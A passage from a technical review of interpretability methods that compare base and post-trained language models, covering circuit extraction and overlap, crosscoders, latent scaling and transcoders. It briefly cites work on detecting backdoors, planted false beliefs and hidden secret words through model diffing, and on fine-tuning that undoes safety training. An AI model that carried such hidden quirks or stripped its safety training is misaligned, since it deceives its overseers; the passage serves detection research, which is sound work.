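$$M = \frac{S_{\text{swapped}} - S_{\text{own}}}{S_{\text{donor}} - S_{\text{own}}}$$

where $S$ is susceptibility. If a checkpoint moves from 0.40 to 0.45 and the donor is at 0.47, $M$ is 0.71. The results were 0.72 and 0.73 in the two directions for the 8-billion Tulu 3, and 0.61 and 0.62 for the 7-billion OLMo 2. The swap therefore moved 61% to 73% of the difference that RL had made. The difference itself is small, though, about 7 percentage points in both models on a related set of hints. And since attention patterns depend on everything computed in earlier layers, the result doesn't show that RL changed the weights of these six layers.

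The team had required in advance that the six layers have more than twice the effect of any control set that avoided both them and the reader layers. Tulu 3 failed this test because two random sets that included layer 17, which contains its main writer head, moved 63% to 74% of the difference. For each model, the team then drew 20 new random sets that also avoided the writer layer, and all of them moved less than 30%. This supports the claim that the change acts through this region of the network, although the team tested the new sets on the same questions that had revealed the role of layer 17.

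Gupta and colleagues list thirteen preset rules that their results did not meet. One was a prediction that changing the readers' attention alone would move most of the difference, but this moved about 36% of it in OLMo 2 and none in Tulu 3. They kept the rules in their own project log, without external timestamps.

They appropriately claim only that post-training does not build the circuit they identified, and note that it may still change these heads and other parts of the model. The evidence comes mostly from multiple-choice questions in English, and most of the tests were run only once. When models wrote free-form answers, resetting the circuit's heads reversed only 15.6% of the switches in Gemma-2-2B and 7.1% in Llama-3.1-8B, where it did hardly better than resetting random heads.

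### Does light training reveal a mechanism or build one?

In the caving study, training on 200 examples took 50 steps. It seems unlikely that so little training could build a circuit from scratch, and several groups have tried to measure whether it can.

Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, count how many bits of useful information a model absorbs from its training data. They record the loss on each example just before the model trains on it, subtract the final model's average loss on new examples, and add up the results:

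$$\text{EDL} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \left[ \ell(\theta_{i-1}; x_i, y_i) - L_{\text{test}}(\theta^*) \right]$$

Here $\theta_{i-1}$ is the model before example $i$ and $\theta^*$ is the final model. Suppose the final loss is 1 bit. If the losses during training are 5, 1, 1, 1 and so on, the excess over the final loss totals 4 bits. One example was enough, which suggests elicitation. If the loss instead falls steadily from 5 to 1 over 10,000 examples, the excess totals about 20,000 bits, which suggests teaching.

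A single example can have a large effect when the model only has to choose among things it can already do. Donoway and colleagues point out that "4", "a simple addition problem" and "2 × 2" are all acceptable responses to "What is 2 + 2?", and one example may show which kind of response the task calls for. If an example fits only one of 1,024 possible rules, it removes ten bits of uncertainty about the rule.

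Experiments support the distinction between eliciting a capability and teaching it. *Bits That Count*, a companion study, found that elicitation takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching a model to a comparable level, and used controlled experiments to link the difference to what the model already knew. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports that training as few as 10 to 100 randomly chosen weights can close as much as half the gap between a pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one.

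Format complicates these measurements because models learn it quickly. In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025), rewarding correct format alone improved results on MATH-500 by about 29%. Donoway and colleagues therefore recommend scoring only the answer when testing whether a model has gained a capability.

A useful check is to try the same methods on a network that certainly lacks the ability. In *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) look for the shortest program that brings a model to a given score, counting any prompts, training data or added weights the program contains. A program of 4,358 bits, about half a kilobyte, took a pretrained Olmo 3 32B to 72.2% on grade-school maths. With the 7B model, their methods reached at most 67.6% from the pretrained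 weights and 1.1% from random weights, so adaptation alone could not have produced the ability. But a random network has no language ability either, so the comparison can't show whether the pretrained model had a finished mechanism or only components useful for building one. The program lengths are also upper bounds, because shorter programs may exist that nobody has found.

Even if a little training is enough to produce a behavior, the base model may still have lacked part of the mechanism, because some new connections take little training to make. In the toy example of the refusal score, changing just one coefficient connects an existing unit $u$. If light training produced refusals this way, it would refute the claim that post-training created $u$, but post-training could still have created the connection. Greenblatt and colleagues raise a related doubt about whether fine-tuning that undoes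 safety training uncovers hidden capabilities or restores lost ones.

To distinguish these possibilities, researchers have to examine the internals of the base model before any further training, as the caving study did with its eight exchanges. If the same attention heads can already produce the behaviour in the base model, training on the 200 examples did not have to create them. If training produces the behaviour but no prompt does, it remains unclear whether training created the mechanism or activated an existing one.

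## Comparing circuits before and after post-training

If no fair prompt makes the base model show a behaviour, researchers can extract and compare the two models' circuits for the task. A new mechanism should appear as attention heads or connections found only in the post-trained model's circuit. However, two circuits extracted from the same model can also differ, so a difference between the base and post-trained circuits is weak evidence of a new mechanism until researchers know how large that variation is.

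### Extracting a circuit

Researchers treat the network as a graph whose nodes are attention heads and MLPs. An edge runs from each component to every later component that reads its output from the residual stream. Even GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges. Testing them all with activation patching would require a separate run of the model for each edge, so most studies estimate the effects from gradients, which are the rates at which the model's output changes when an activation changes slightly.

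The method, edge attribution patching, needs pairs of prompts such as "The keys on the cabinet" and "The key on the cabinet", and a measure of the output, here how strongly the model prefers "are" to "is". The score of an edge is the difference in the sending component's output between the two prompts, multiplied by the gradient of this measure at the receiving component's input. The scores are fast to compute but only roughly approximate the effect of patching an edge. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) found a weak correlation between such scores and the results of real patching ($R^2 = 0.27$).

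One reason is that a gradient describes only small changes. If the model is already certain of "are", a slight change to one component makes no difference and the gradient is zero, even though the full change might flip the answer. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, therefore average the gradient over several blends of the two prompts, a technique called integrated gradients:

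$$s(u \to v) = (a'_u - a_u) \cdot \frac{1}{m} \sum_{k=1}^{m} \frac{\partial L\left(e' + \frac{k}{m}(e - e')\right)}{\partial h_v}$$

Here $a_u$ and $a'_u$ are the outputs of component $u$ on the original and the altered prompt, $e$ and $e'$ are the prompts' token embeddings, $h_v$ is the input to component $v$, and $L$ is the loss. Suppose $u$'s output changes by 2, and the gradients at five blends are 1, 1, 0.5, 0 and 0. The average gradient is 0.5, so the edge's score is $2 \times 0.5 = 1$. With only the gradient at the original prompt, the score would be 0.

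The researcher keeps the highest-scoring edges and measures the circuit's faithfulness, here by giving every other edge its activation from the altered prompt. On subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 small, the single-gradient version produced completely unfaithful circuits with fewer than 1,000 edges, while integrated gradients avoided this failure.

### Measuring the overlap

The usual measure is Jaccard overlap, the number of items that two sets share divided by the number that appear in either. If the ten most important heads in each model include 8 in common, the two lists contain 12 different heads between them, and the overlap is 8/12, or 0.67. With 9 in common, the overlap is 9/11, or 0.82, so a single head changes it by about 0.15.

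Jaccard overlap ignores order within the lists and everything below the cut-off. Rank correlation uses the full ranking. It is 1 if all the components are in the same order for both models and about 0 if the orders are unrelated. But most components hardly matter for a given task, so the correlation depends largely on the order of the unimportant ones.

Researchers then compare the overlap with chance. Llama-3.2-3B has 672 attention heads, so two random sets of ten share $10 \times 10 / 672$, or 0.15 heads on average. About 14% of such pairs share at least one head, and the probability of sharing eight or more is about $2 \times 10^{-15}$. Any real relation between the two circuits will produce more overlap than this, so above-chance overlap is weak evidence that the mechanism is the same.

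### Knowledge conflicts

Pandere and colleagues made such a comparison in their study of false statements, using 764 prompts for Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen-2.5-3B and 870 for Gemma-3-4B. Each prompt gives a false statement, such as the one about Lionel Messi, and then repeats it without the last word. Context heads push the model toward the answer in the prompt, and memory heads push it toward the answer in its memory. The team scored heads by a simple gradient and edges by integrated gradients. They set the rules for interpreting the overlaps in advance, counting an overlap above 0.6 as high and one below 0.3 as low.

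| Head overlap | Edge overlap | Change in behaviour | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | Small | No change |
| High | High | Large | Reweighted, same connections |
| High | Low | Large | Reweighted, connections rewired |
| Low | Low | Large | Rewired |

Behaviour changed a great deal in all three families. Each head overlap below is the average of two overlaps, one for the top ten context heads and one for the top ten memory heads. The edge overlaps are for the top 50 edges.

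| Family | Follows the false statement: base | Instruction-tuned | Head overlap | Edge overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 67.5% | 26.3% | 0.74 | 0.61 |
| Qwen | 64.5% | 22.0% | 0.60 | 0.39 |
| Gemma | 87.0% | 36.9% | 0.82 | 0.54 |

Pandere and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning reweighted the circuit in all three model families. It preserved the connections in Llama, but the evidence on connections was ambiguous in Qwen and Gemma. The important heads stayed in the upper half of the network, and only two or three per family switched between favouring context and favouring memory. The change in behaviour was narrow, because when the team expanded the false statement into a short passage with supporting detail, the tuned models followed it 88% to 99% of the time, almost as often as the base models.

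Next they intervened on the five strongest context heads and the five strongest memory heads. They amplified each group's output, replaced it with an average, or set it to zero, and predicted whether each intervention would make the model follow the false statement more or less often. All 36 results (six interventions on six models) went in the predicted direction. Suppressing the context heads lowered the rate of following the false statement by 31 to 83 percentage points in the base models and by 10 to 34 in the tuned models, which started from lower rates. Intervening on random sets of five late heads had almost no effect on average.

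This is good evidence that the selected heads affect the choice in every model. It is weaker than 36 independent successes would be, since averaging and zeroing the same five heads will usually push the model the same way. It also doesn't show that a change in these heads' strength caused the change in behaviour. One way to test that would be to copy the heads' activations from the base model into the tuned one and see whether it starts following false statements again. Pandere and colleagues leave such cross-model patching to future work, so the conclusion that post-training reweighted these heads is partly an inference by elimination, based on behaviour changing while the list of important heads mostly stayed the same.

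### Do the thresholds support the verdict?

The heads are mostly the same before and after post-training. Gemma's average overlap is well above the 0.6 threshold. Qwen's is barely above it, with 8 of 10 context heads and 7 of 10 memory heads shared. If one more context head had differed, Qwen's average would have been 0.54, which is in a range the table doesn't cover. When all heads are ranked together by importance, Qwen's overlap is higher for the top ten (0.82) but again 0.54 for the top twenty.

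The bands also make it hard for a result to count as rewiring. With lists of ten heads, "low" overlap means the models share four or fewer, so training could replace half of the most important heads without counting as rewiring. By design, edge overlap can't change a classification based on the heads. Even if Qwen's edge overlap had been zero, the result would have been classified as "reweighting with rewired connections".

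The published overlaps imply that the pretrained and tuned models share 38 of their top 50 edges in Llama, 35 in Gemma and 28 in Qwen. Llama's overlap counts as "high" by a single edge, because 37 shared edges would give 0.59. In Qwen, 22 of the tuned model's top 50 edges are missing from the pretrained model's top 50, so it is hard to describe the wiring as the same. A measure that gives most weight to the top of the list also puts Qwen (0.53) well below the other two (0.83). The evidence supports the claim that all three families largely kept their important heads, but for Qwen and Gemma it doesn't show whether those heads still work together in the same way.

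The lower edge overlaps don't establish that training rewired anything either. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) repeatedly extracted circuits from the same model, each time resampling the same prompts with replacement. The average overlap between circuits was 0.56. For the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.2-1B, it ranged from 0.33 to 0.69, depending on the task. So two circuits extracted from the same model can overlap as little as Qwen's base and tuned circuits do.

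The comparison is loose, because their circuits were often much smaller than 50 edges, and new datasets from the same generators gave a higher average of 0.79. A better baseline would come from splitting the 764 prompts in half and extracting a circuit from base Qwen on each half. If the two circuits overlapped by 0.4, the difference between base and tuned Qwen could be noise. If they overlapped by 0.8, training probably did change many connections. Pandere and colleagues compared their overlaps with chance but not with the variation that comes from resampling the prompts. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest that researchers call a circuit stable only if its average overlap across at least 100 resamples exceeds 0.8.

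### Swapping the circuits

Running each circuit in the other setting is a more informative test. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, show why overlap alone can mislead. They gave five Pythia models (70 million to 1.4 billion parameters) sequences of random words in which the model had to copy a word from an earlier repetition, and varied only the frequency of the words. The 75 circuits they extracted differed between common and rare words, but the edges specific to one frequency range also helped on the others, which suggests that the circuits were not specialized. In all models above 70 million parameters, the edges shared by most ranges recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Repeated extractions within one frequency range also gave different circuits that worked equally well.

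The test can detect real differences. Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and answer from memory after another. They confirmed by ablation that six of these models used different components for the two rules. Using their method on those six, they found that the circuits differed in function as well as structure.

For post-training, this means running the base model's circuit in the tuned model and the tuned model's circuit in the base model, as Prakash and colleagues did with Llama's 72 entity-tracking heads. Because their test kept whole heads, it could not show whether the connections between the heads had changed. Makou and colleagues found that keeping all outgoing edges of the selected components, instead of only the selected edges, can raise a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

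Each circuit needs to be tested in place of the other. Hanna and colleagues compared a circuit for naming a word's category with one for naming a capital's country, and found a component overlap of 0.58. The category circuit reached 61% faithfulness on the capitals task, but the capitals circuit reached only 20% on the category task. The category circuit was much larger, so it had a better chance of containing whatever the other task needed. The same asymmetry could appear between a large circuit from a tuned model and a small one from its base.

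### Heads that only look new

A head can look new in the tuned model's top-ten list even if its score has barely changed. For example, it might rank 11th in the base model with a score of 0.099 and 10th in the tuned model with 0.101. The cut-off also affects edge overlap. In the knowledge-conflict study, the overlap was 0.67 in all three families for the top 10 edges, and between 0.35 and 0.47 for the top 1,000. Choosing the cut-off in advance, as Pandere and colleagues did, prevents researchers from picking a convenient one, but the result still depends on the cut-off.

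The opposite error is more serious for anyone looking for new mechanisms. If post-training creates one important head and leaves the other nine in place, the overlap is 0.82 and the heads count as preserved under the rule above. So researchers need to examine the heads that don't match, however high the overlap is. They can look up each one's score and rank in the base model and ablate it in both models. Reports of heads that become active after reasoning training need the same check.

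A head that first appears in the tuned circuit may also be a backup that the base model already had. Backup heads compensate when a more important head is missing, which McGrath and colleagues (2023) called the Hydra effect. If post-training weakens the main head, the backup may take over. Attribution in the intact base model can miss the backup because it contributes little there, but ablating the base model's main head and extracting the circuit again would reveal it.

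Circuits can also differ because the prompts differ. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, extracted a circuit for each of 1,000 subject–verb agreement prompts in GPT-2 small. The sentence templates fell into two groups, and circuits from different groups shared almost no edges. Méloux and colleagues found an average overlap of 0.80 after paraphrasing, but they studied other tasks, so the effect of wording seems to vary. Matching the two models' prompts is therefore as important for comparing circuits as it is for comparing behaviour.

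Pandere and colleagues gave both models the same tokens, without a chat template. The drawback is that they studied the tuned models outside the format people use them in. Extracting circuits from both models in both formats would separate the effect of post-training from the effect of the format, if the base model can do the task in the chat format.

The altered prompts also matter, because attribution measures only what differs within a pair. In *Beyond Patching*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) try to rank components without altered prompts by averaging gradients over paraphrases of the same prompt and looking for directions that many prompts share. The method roughly matched or outperformed edge attribution on twelve tasks, but they tested it only in GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M, not on what post-training changes.

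### Circuits that are not specific to the task

A stable circuit that appears in both models may still reveal little about the behaviour, because its components may matter for almost everything the model does. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, measured this in five models on six tasks, including addition, logic and school science questions. They built a circuit for each example from the top 10% of components, and a task circuit from the components that appeared in at least half of the example circuits. They then did the same with individual MLP neurons.

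| Measure (integrated gradients) | Heads and MLPs | MLP neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Share of an example's circuit that belongs to the task circuit (median) | 88.6% | 3.9% |
| Extra accuracy lost when ablating a task's own circuit instead of another task's | 0.7 points | 29.4 points |

Circuits made of heads and MLPs were consistent across examples, but ablating one task's circuit damaged a second task almost as much as ablating the second task's own circuit. Circuits for different tasks overlapped by 0.56 on average. When Li and Subramani extracted circuits for the same task with two attribution methods, the overlap was only 0.23, so the choice of method affected the circuit more than the choice of task did.

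An overlap of 0.6 between a base model and its tuned version is less impressive than it looks against the random baseline, since unrelated tasks within one model can reach nearly the same figure. This applies only partly to the knowledge-conflict study, because its overlaps count only attention heads, and 14 of the 17 components common to all six tasks in Llama-3.2-3B were MLPs. The random-head ablations also rule out the possibility that any five late heads would have had the same effect, but showing that the selected heads are specific to knowledge conflicts would require ablating them on unrelated tasks.

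Smaller units don't solve the problem, because neuron circuits, though more specific, vary so much between examples that two models could appear to differ simply because the prompts differed. Li and Subramani also tried sparse features in Gemma-2-2B and found them about as specific as neurons and only somewhat more consistent. On average, 17.3% of an example's sparse-feature circuit belonged to the task circuit, compared with 9.4% for neurons in the same model.

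## Comparing features before and after post-training

Matching circuits can still carry different information, so researchers also compare the features in the activations of the pretrained and post-trained models. They rarely know in advance which features to look for, so they train a separate, much simpler network to find them.

### Sparse dictionaries

A residual stream vector has a few thousand dimensions, but a language model seems to represent far more features than that. This is possible because only a few features are active on any one token, so their directions can overlap without much interference. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to recover the directions. It turns an activation vector $a$ into a long list of feature activations $f$, almost all of them zero, and then rebuilds the vector from that list:

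$$f = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,a + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{a} = \sum_i f_i\, d_i + b_{\text{dec}}$$

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, and $d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$. Together the directions form the dictionary. Training minimises

$$\|a - \hat{a}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i \|d_i\|$$

The first term of the training loss is the reconstruction error. The second, an L1 penalty, increases the loss for every active feature in proportion to its activation and the length of its direction, which keeps the number of active features small. Researchers then work out what a feature represents from the texts that activate it most.

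Two SAEs trained on the same model from different random starting points find partly different features. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, lists this instability among the known problems of SAEs. If we trained one SAE on the pretrained model and another on the post-trained model, the second would therefore contain features that the first lacks, even if post-training had changed nothing.

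### One dictionary for two models

Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced a dictionary that covers both models at once. The base and chat models read the same text. At each token, the crosscoder combines their activations, $h^{\text{base}}$ and $h^{\text{chat}}$, into a single list of feature activations:

$$f_j = \text{ReLU}\left(e_j^{\text{base}} \cdot h^{\text{base}} + e_j^{\text{chat}} \cdot h^{\text{chat}} + b_j\right)$$

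Each feature has one activation but two directions, and the crosscoder uses one to rebuild each model's vector:

$$\hat{h}^{\text{base}} = \sum_j f_j\, d_j^{\text{base}} + b^{\text{base}}, \qquad \hat{h}^{\text{chat}} = \sum_j f_j\, d_j^{\text{chat}} + b^{\text{chat}}$$

The loss adds the two reconstruction errors and a penalty:

$$\|h^{\text{base}} - \hat{h}^{\text{base}}\|^2 + \|h^{\text{chat}} - \hat{h}^{\text{chat}}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_j f_j \left(\|d_j^{\text{base}}\| + \|d_j^{\text{chat}}\|\right)$$

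Adding the two lengths in the penalty pushes features to belong to one model. If a feature's chat direction has length 1 and its base direction has length 0.1, removing the base direction lowers the sum from 1.1 to 1. A penalty on the length of the two directions joined into one vector would fall only from 1.005 to 1.

A feature that matters only to the chat model should end up with a base direction of almost no length. The relative norm measures this:

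$$\Delta_j = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{\|d_j^{\text{chat}}\| - \|d_j^{\text{base}}\|}{\max\left(\|d_j^{\text{chat}}\|, \|d_j^{\text{base}}\|\right)}\right)$$

The relative norm difference between a feature's base and chat directions is 1 if the base direction is zero, 0 if the chat direction is zero, and 0.5 if they are equally long. Features are usually labeled "chat-only" from 0.9 upward, "shared" between 0.4 and 0.6, and "base-only" up to 0.1. A feature labeled chat-only can therefore have a base direction up to a fifth as long as its chat direction.

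Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with a million features on a middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. The features fell into three clear groups, one shared by both models and one specific to each, with four to five thousand features in each model-specific group. Most of the model-specific features had no obvious meaning. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues later found in similar models (*Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*) that such features were active about ten times as often as shared ones, and that many of them were active on unrelated kinds of text.

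### How the penalty creates false chat-only features

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, repeated the comparison on the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, with 73,728 features at the middle layer. They used the relative norm to label 3,176 features chat-only. They also showed two ways the L1 penalty can cause features that both models have to be labelled chat-only.

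Complete shrinkage can make a feature look exclusive to the chat model when the base model also has it. Suppose a feature contributes 1.0 to the chat model's activations and 0.3 to the base model's, and training chooses each direction's length $b$ to minimise $(c - b)^2 + 0.8b$, where $c$ is the true contribution. The best length is 0.6 for the chat model. For the base model it is zero, because any positive length adds more to the penalty than it removes from the squared error. The feature therefore gets a relative norm of 1, which marks it as chat-only, although the base model has it at 30% of the chat model's strength.

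The other error is latent decoupling, in which the crosscoder splits a shared concept into a chat-only feature and a base-only feature. If a shared feature has activation 2 and a direction of length 1 in each model, its penalty is $2 \times (1 + 1) = 4$. Two separate features have the same total penalty, $2 \times (1 + 0) + 2 \times (0 + 1) = 4$, and reconstruct the activations equally well, so the loss does not favor the correct description.

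Minder and colleagues found 109 pairs of chat-only and base-only features that pointed in nearly the same direction (cosine similarity above 0.9). Some pairs were often active together, as decoupling predicts.

A different sparsity rule, BatchTopK, avoids much of the problem. It keeps a fixed average number of active features per token across each batch of text. It has no penalty that pulls short directions to zero, and the limit discourages using two active features for one concept, since each takes up a place. With this rule, only 134 of the crosscoder's features counted as chat-only.

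### Latent scaling

To find out which labels were wrong, the team measured how well each feature's chat direction explains the base model's activations. For feature $j$, they found the multiplier that fits best over many tokens $x_i$:

$$\beta_j^{\text{base}} = \underset{\beta}{\operatorname{argmin}} \sum_i \left\| \beta f_j(x_i)\, d_j^{\text{chat}} - h^{\text{base}}(x_i) \right\|^2$$

The same calculation on the chat model's activations gives $\beta_j^{\text{chat}}$, and the ratio of the two is $\nu_j = \beta_j^{\text{base}} / \beta_j^{\text{chat}}$. If the concept is either absent or present at a fixed strength, $\beta$ is that strength times the share of the feature's active tokens on which the concept is present. For example, if the concept is present on all of those tokens in the chat model and on 30% of them in the base model, the ratio is 0.3.

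Two versions of the ratio distinguish the two failures. The error ratio, $\nu^\varepsilon$, applies the fit to the part of each model's activations that the crosscoder's other features don't explain. A high value points to shrinkage, because the base model's activations contain the feature but the crosscoder doesn't reconstruct it. The reconstruction ratio, $\nu^r$, applies the fit to the crosscoder's reconstructions. A high value points to decoupling, because other features already reconstruct the concept for the base model. Minder and colleagues call a chat-only feature genuinely chat-specific if $\nu^r$ is below 0.5 and $\nu^\varepsilon$ is below 0.2.

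Most of the 3,176 features failed. The table shows the results for all the pairs of models the team compared. A label counts as false there if the ratio is above 0.6, a looser threshold than those cut-offs.

| Models compared | L1: labelled new | L1: false | BatchTopK: labelled new | BatchTopK: false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, base and chat | 3,176 | 67.1% | 134 | 0.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base and chat | 2,442 | 49.5% | 97 | 13.4% |
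| Llama 3.2 1B, base and chat | 1,844 | 58.1% | 17 | 11.8% |
| Gemma 2 2B chat, before and after medical training | 246 | 95.5% | 0 | none to check |
| Distilled Qwen 1.5B, before and after long RL | 59 | 98.3% | 0 | none to check |

If a paper reports thousands of new features from an L1 crosscoder, half or more are probably artifacts unless the researchers ran a check like this one. We can't infer much about BatchTopK's accuracy from the two zeros in the lower rows, because it labelled no features as new in either pair. The zeros are some evidence that narrower training adds few features, but both pairs start from models that had already been post-trained.

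The BatchTopK crosscoder labels fewer features as chat-only than the L1 crosscoder does, but it finds more features that are new. In Gemma, 301 of its features had latent scaling ratios below 0.2, compared with 13 in the L1 crosscoder. The relative norm labeled only 134 BatchTopK features as chat-only, so it missed at least 167 of the 301. Latent scaling is therefore worth running on the whole dictionary, not just the features labeled chat-only.

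### What the chat-specific features represent

The BatchTopK features that survived are easy to interpret. One is active on requests for harmful instructions and another on stereotypes about groups of people. Others respond to false statements by the user, to jokes, or to requests for a summary. A feature for questions about personal experience reached 57.1 on "When were you scared?" and 15.7 on "When are people scared?"

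Steering suggests that the two refusal features affect behaviour in different ways. When the team added the harmful-request feature while the chat model read "How do I make cheese?", the model first refused and mentioned safety precautions. With the stereotype feature added at five times its highest normal activation, it warned about stereotypes instead. In both cases it then discussed making cheese. The comparison used a single prompt, so it illustrates the features' effects but does not measure them.

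A broader test measured how much the features account for the difference between the models. The team ran the base model up to the middle layer, added a chosen set of features along their chat directions, and passed the result through the chat model's remaining layers. They then measured the KL divergence between this output and the chat model's normal output, which is zero when the two probability distributions are identical.

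Adding all the features reduced the divergence by 59% over full responses and by 78% over nine tokens near the start. The team then took the 3,176 BatchTopK features with the highest relative norms and split them in half. At the start of the response, the upper half reduced the divergence by 50% and the lower half by 6%. In the L1 crosscoder, ranking by relative norm didn't identify the more important half, but ranking by latent scaling did.

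So when the crosscoder uses BatchTopK, the norm identifies features that matter. But the upper half contains 1,588 features, and only 134 features have the chat-only label, so those alone don't account for the 50%. The crosscoder also misses a great deal. Over full responses, the part of the chat model's activations that it failed to reconstruct closed slightly more of the gap than the part it did reconstruct.

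About 40% of the chat-only features activate mainly on chat template tokens. When Minder and colleagues used the chat model's activations at template tokens and the base model's everywhere else, the output was as close to the chat model's as with the 1,588 features, or slightly closer. Much of what chat training changed at this layer is therefore at these few positions.

Many base models can't handle the chat template, though, so a feature may be missing from them only because of the format. Other researchers trained a crosscoder on the same two models without the template, and 1.6% of its features were labelled chat-only, compared with 4.3% for the L1 crosscoder trained with the template. Their crosscoder also had a much smaller dictionary, so the template may explain only part of the gap.

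### A new feature, or an old one in a new place?

Latent scaling compares the two models on the same tokens, so if the base model represents a concept only on other text, the ratio will be close to zero and the feature will appear chat-specific. In about 60% of the 109 matching pairs, the chat-only and base-only features were active mainly in different contexts. Post-training may have kept those directions and changed what activates them, which is a much weaker claim than saying it created new features. Minder and colleagues say that a crosscoder can't distinguish between these two possibilities.

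A shared feature can also hide a change. Lindsey and colleagues found a few thousand shared features whose directions in the two models were unrelated or even opposed, and suspected that the fine-tuned model was using an old concept in a new way.

Yu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding On-Policy Distillation*, found a way to measure changes in use. In on-policy distillation, a student model writes its own responses and a teacher model scores every token. Their crosscoder covers the student before training, the student after it, and the teacher. Its single list of activations doesn't reveal which model made a feature active, so the team put one version of the student into both student inputs:

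$$z_s = \text{enc}(h_s, h_s, h_{\text{teacher}})$$

Researchers read the model's features before and after post-training and compared them. The teacher's input stays fixed, so any difference comes from the student.

Training with three different teachers created no new features in the student and transferred none from the teachers. Activation frequency changed by less than 20% for over 98% of the frequently used features. The larger changes were in features for words that steer reasoning. With one teacher, the student's feature for "Wait" became 35% less frequent, close to the teacher's level. An SFT warm-up on the teacher's responses also added no features, whereas Shi and colleagues (2026) had found that SFT on solutions from a separate, stronger model did add some.

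### Changes that a crosscoder misses

A crosscoder may find no new features even if post-training created some, because it has room for only a limited number and the two models share most of theirs. Minder and colleagues give an example in which a shared feature lowers the error by 0.6 in each model, 1.2 in total, while a chat-specific feature lowers it by 1.0 in the chat model alone. The crosscoder will keep the shared feature, even though the chat-specific one matters more to the chat model.

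This problem is worst for small changes. *Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026) tested crosscoders on ten models fine-tuned to have a known quirk, such as believing a false fact or hiding a secret word. A BatchTopK crosscoder found a feature behind the quirk in only four or five of them (the paper gives both counts). The paper's own version, which reserves 80% of the dictionary for features that aren't shared and adds a loss term for the difference between the two models' activations, found one in all ten. On two identical models, every relative norm stayed between 0.492 and 0.506, so it produced no false differences.

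Yu and colleagues used a BatchTopK crosscoder on student models whose activations changed by only 7% to 12% of their length in training. Such a crosscoder could miss a new feature when the change is this small. Their evidence that training reweights existing features is good, but it doesn't rule out a few rare new ones.

In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026), Jiralerspong and Bricken reserved space in the crosscoder for features exclusive to each of two models. On artificial data, this recovered more of the truly exclusive features but usually produced more false positives too. They also proposed a check that doesn't rely on the crosscoder. They translate a feature's direction into the other model with a separately trained linear map, steer both models, and compare their behaviour. If both respond in the same way, the feature probably isn't exclusive.

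Kassem and colleagues ran a similar check by steering the models from before fine-tuning. One of the fine-tuned models had learned false facts about baking. Before fine-tuning, this model correctly denied that professional bakers recommend preheating the oven to 450°F, but it agreed once the researchers added the "new" direction. This suggests that the later layers could already use that direction, but not that the model ever produced it by itself before fine-tuning.

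A simpler option is to train an SAE only on the difference between the two models' activation vectors. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) compares this method with a crosscoder. Features that post-training left unchanged cancel out, so the SAE doesn't have to represent them. But a feature that post-training only strengthened also leaves a difference, so researchers still need to search the base model for the same direction when the SAE finds a feature.

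### Dictionaries trained on one model, and transcoders

Training a dictionary takes a lot of compute, so researchers often reuse one. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) applied an SAE dictionary of 2.1 million features, all learned from the base model of GPT-4o, to post-trained versions. This works well for finding old features that have become more active, but poorly for finding new ones, since the dictionary was trained only on the base model.

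A base model's SAEs may also fit the post-trained model badly. *DLM-Scope* (2026) tested this on Dream-7B, a diffusion language model, which fills in masked tokens instead of writing from left to right. The base model's SAEs transferred well to the instruction-tuned version at five depths, but not at the deepest layer tested. An SAE can also fit well on average and still miss a feature that is rarely active.

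SAEs and crosscoders describe what a model represents at some point, but not how it got there. For that, researchers use transcoders. A transcoder takes the input $x$ of an MLP and learns to predict the MLP's output through a sparse list of features:

$$\text{MLP}(x) \approx W_{\text{dec}}\,\text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}) + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Each feature has an encoder direction, which determines when it is active, and a decoder direction, which it adds to the residual stream. The dot product of an earlier feature's decoder direction with a later feature's encoder direction measures how strongly the earlier feature directly affects the later one. Researchers can follow these connections to trace a circuit, such as one from a planted concept to the gate features that control whether a model reports it.

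A transcoder approximates one model's MLP. If its features are inactive in the base model, the base model may lack the computation, or it may do the same computation along directions the transcoder never learned. Measuring the transcoder's prediction error on both models is an easy first check. A much larger error on the base model would make the inactivity hard to interpret.

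## An anomaly-detection circuit that appears after preference training

The most fully documented report of a new mechanism concerns a model's ability to detect that someone has altered its activations. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) traced this ability in Google's Gemma3-27B to a circuit that they describe as absent in base models. They also tested Ai2's OLMo-3.1-32B at each public training stage and found that the ability first appears at the direct preference optimization (DPO) stage.

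### Concept injection

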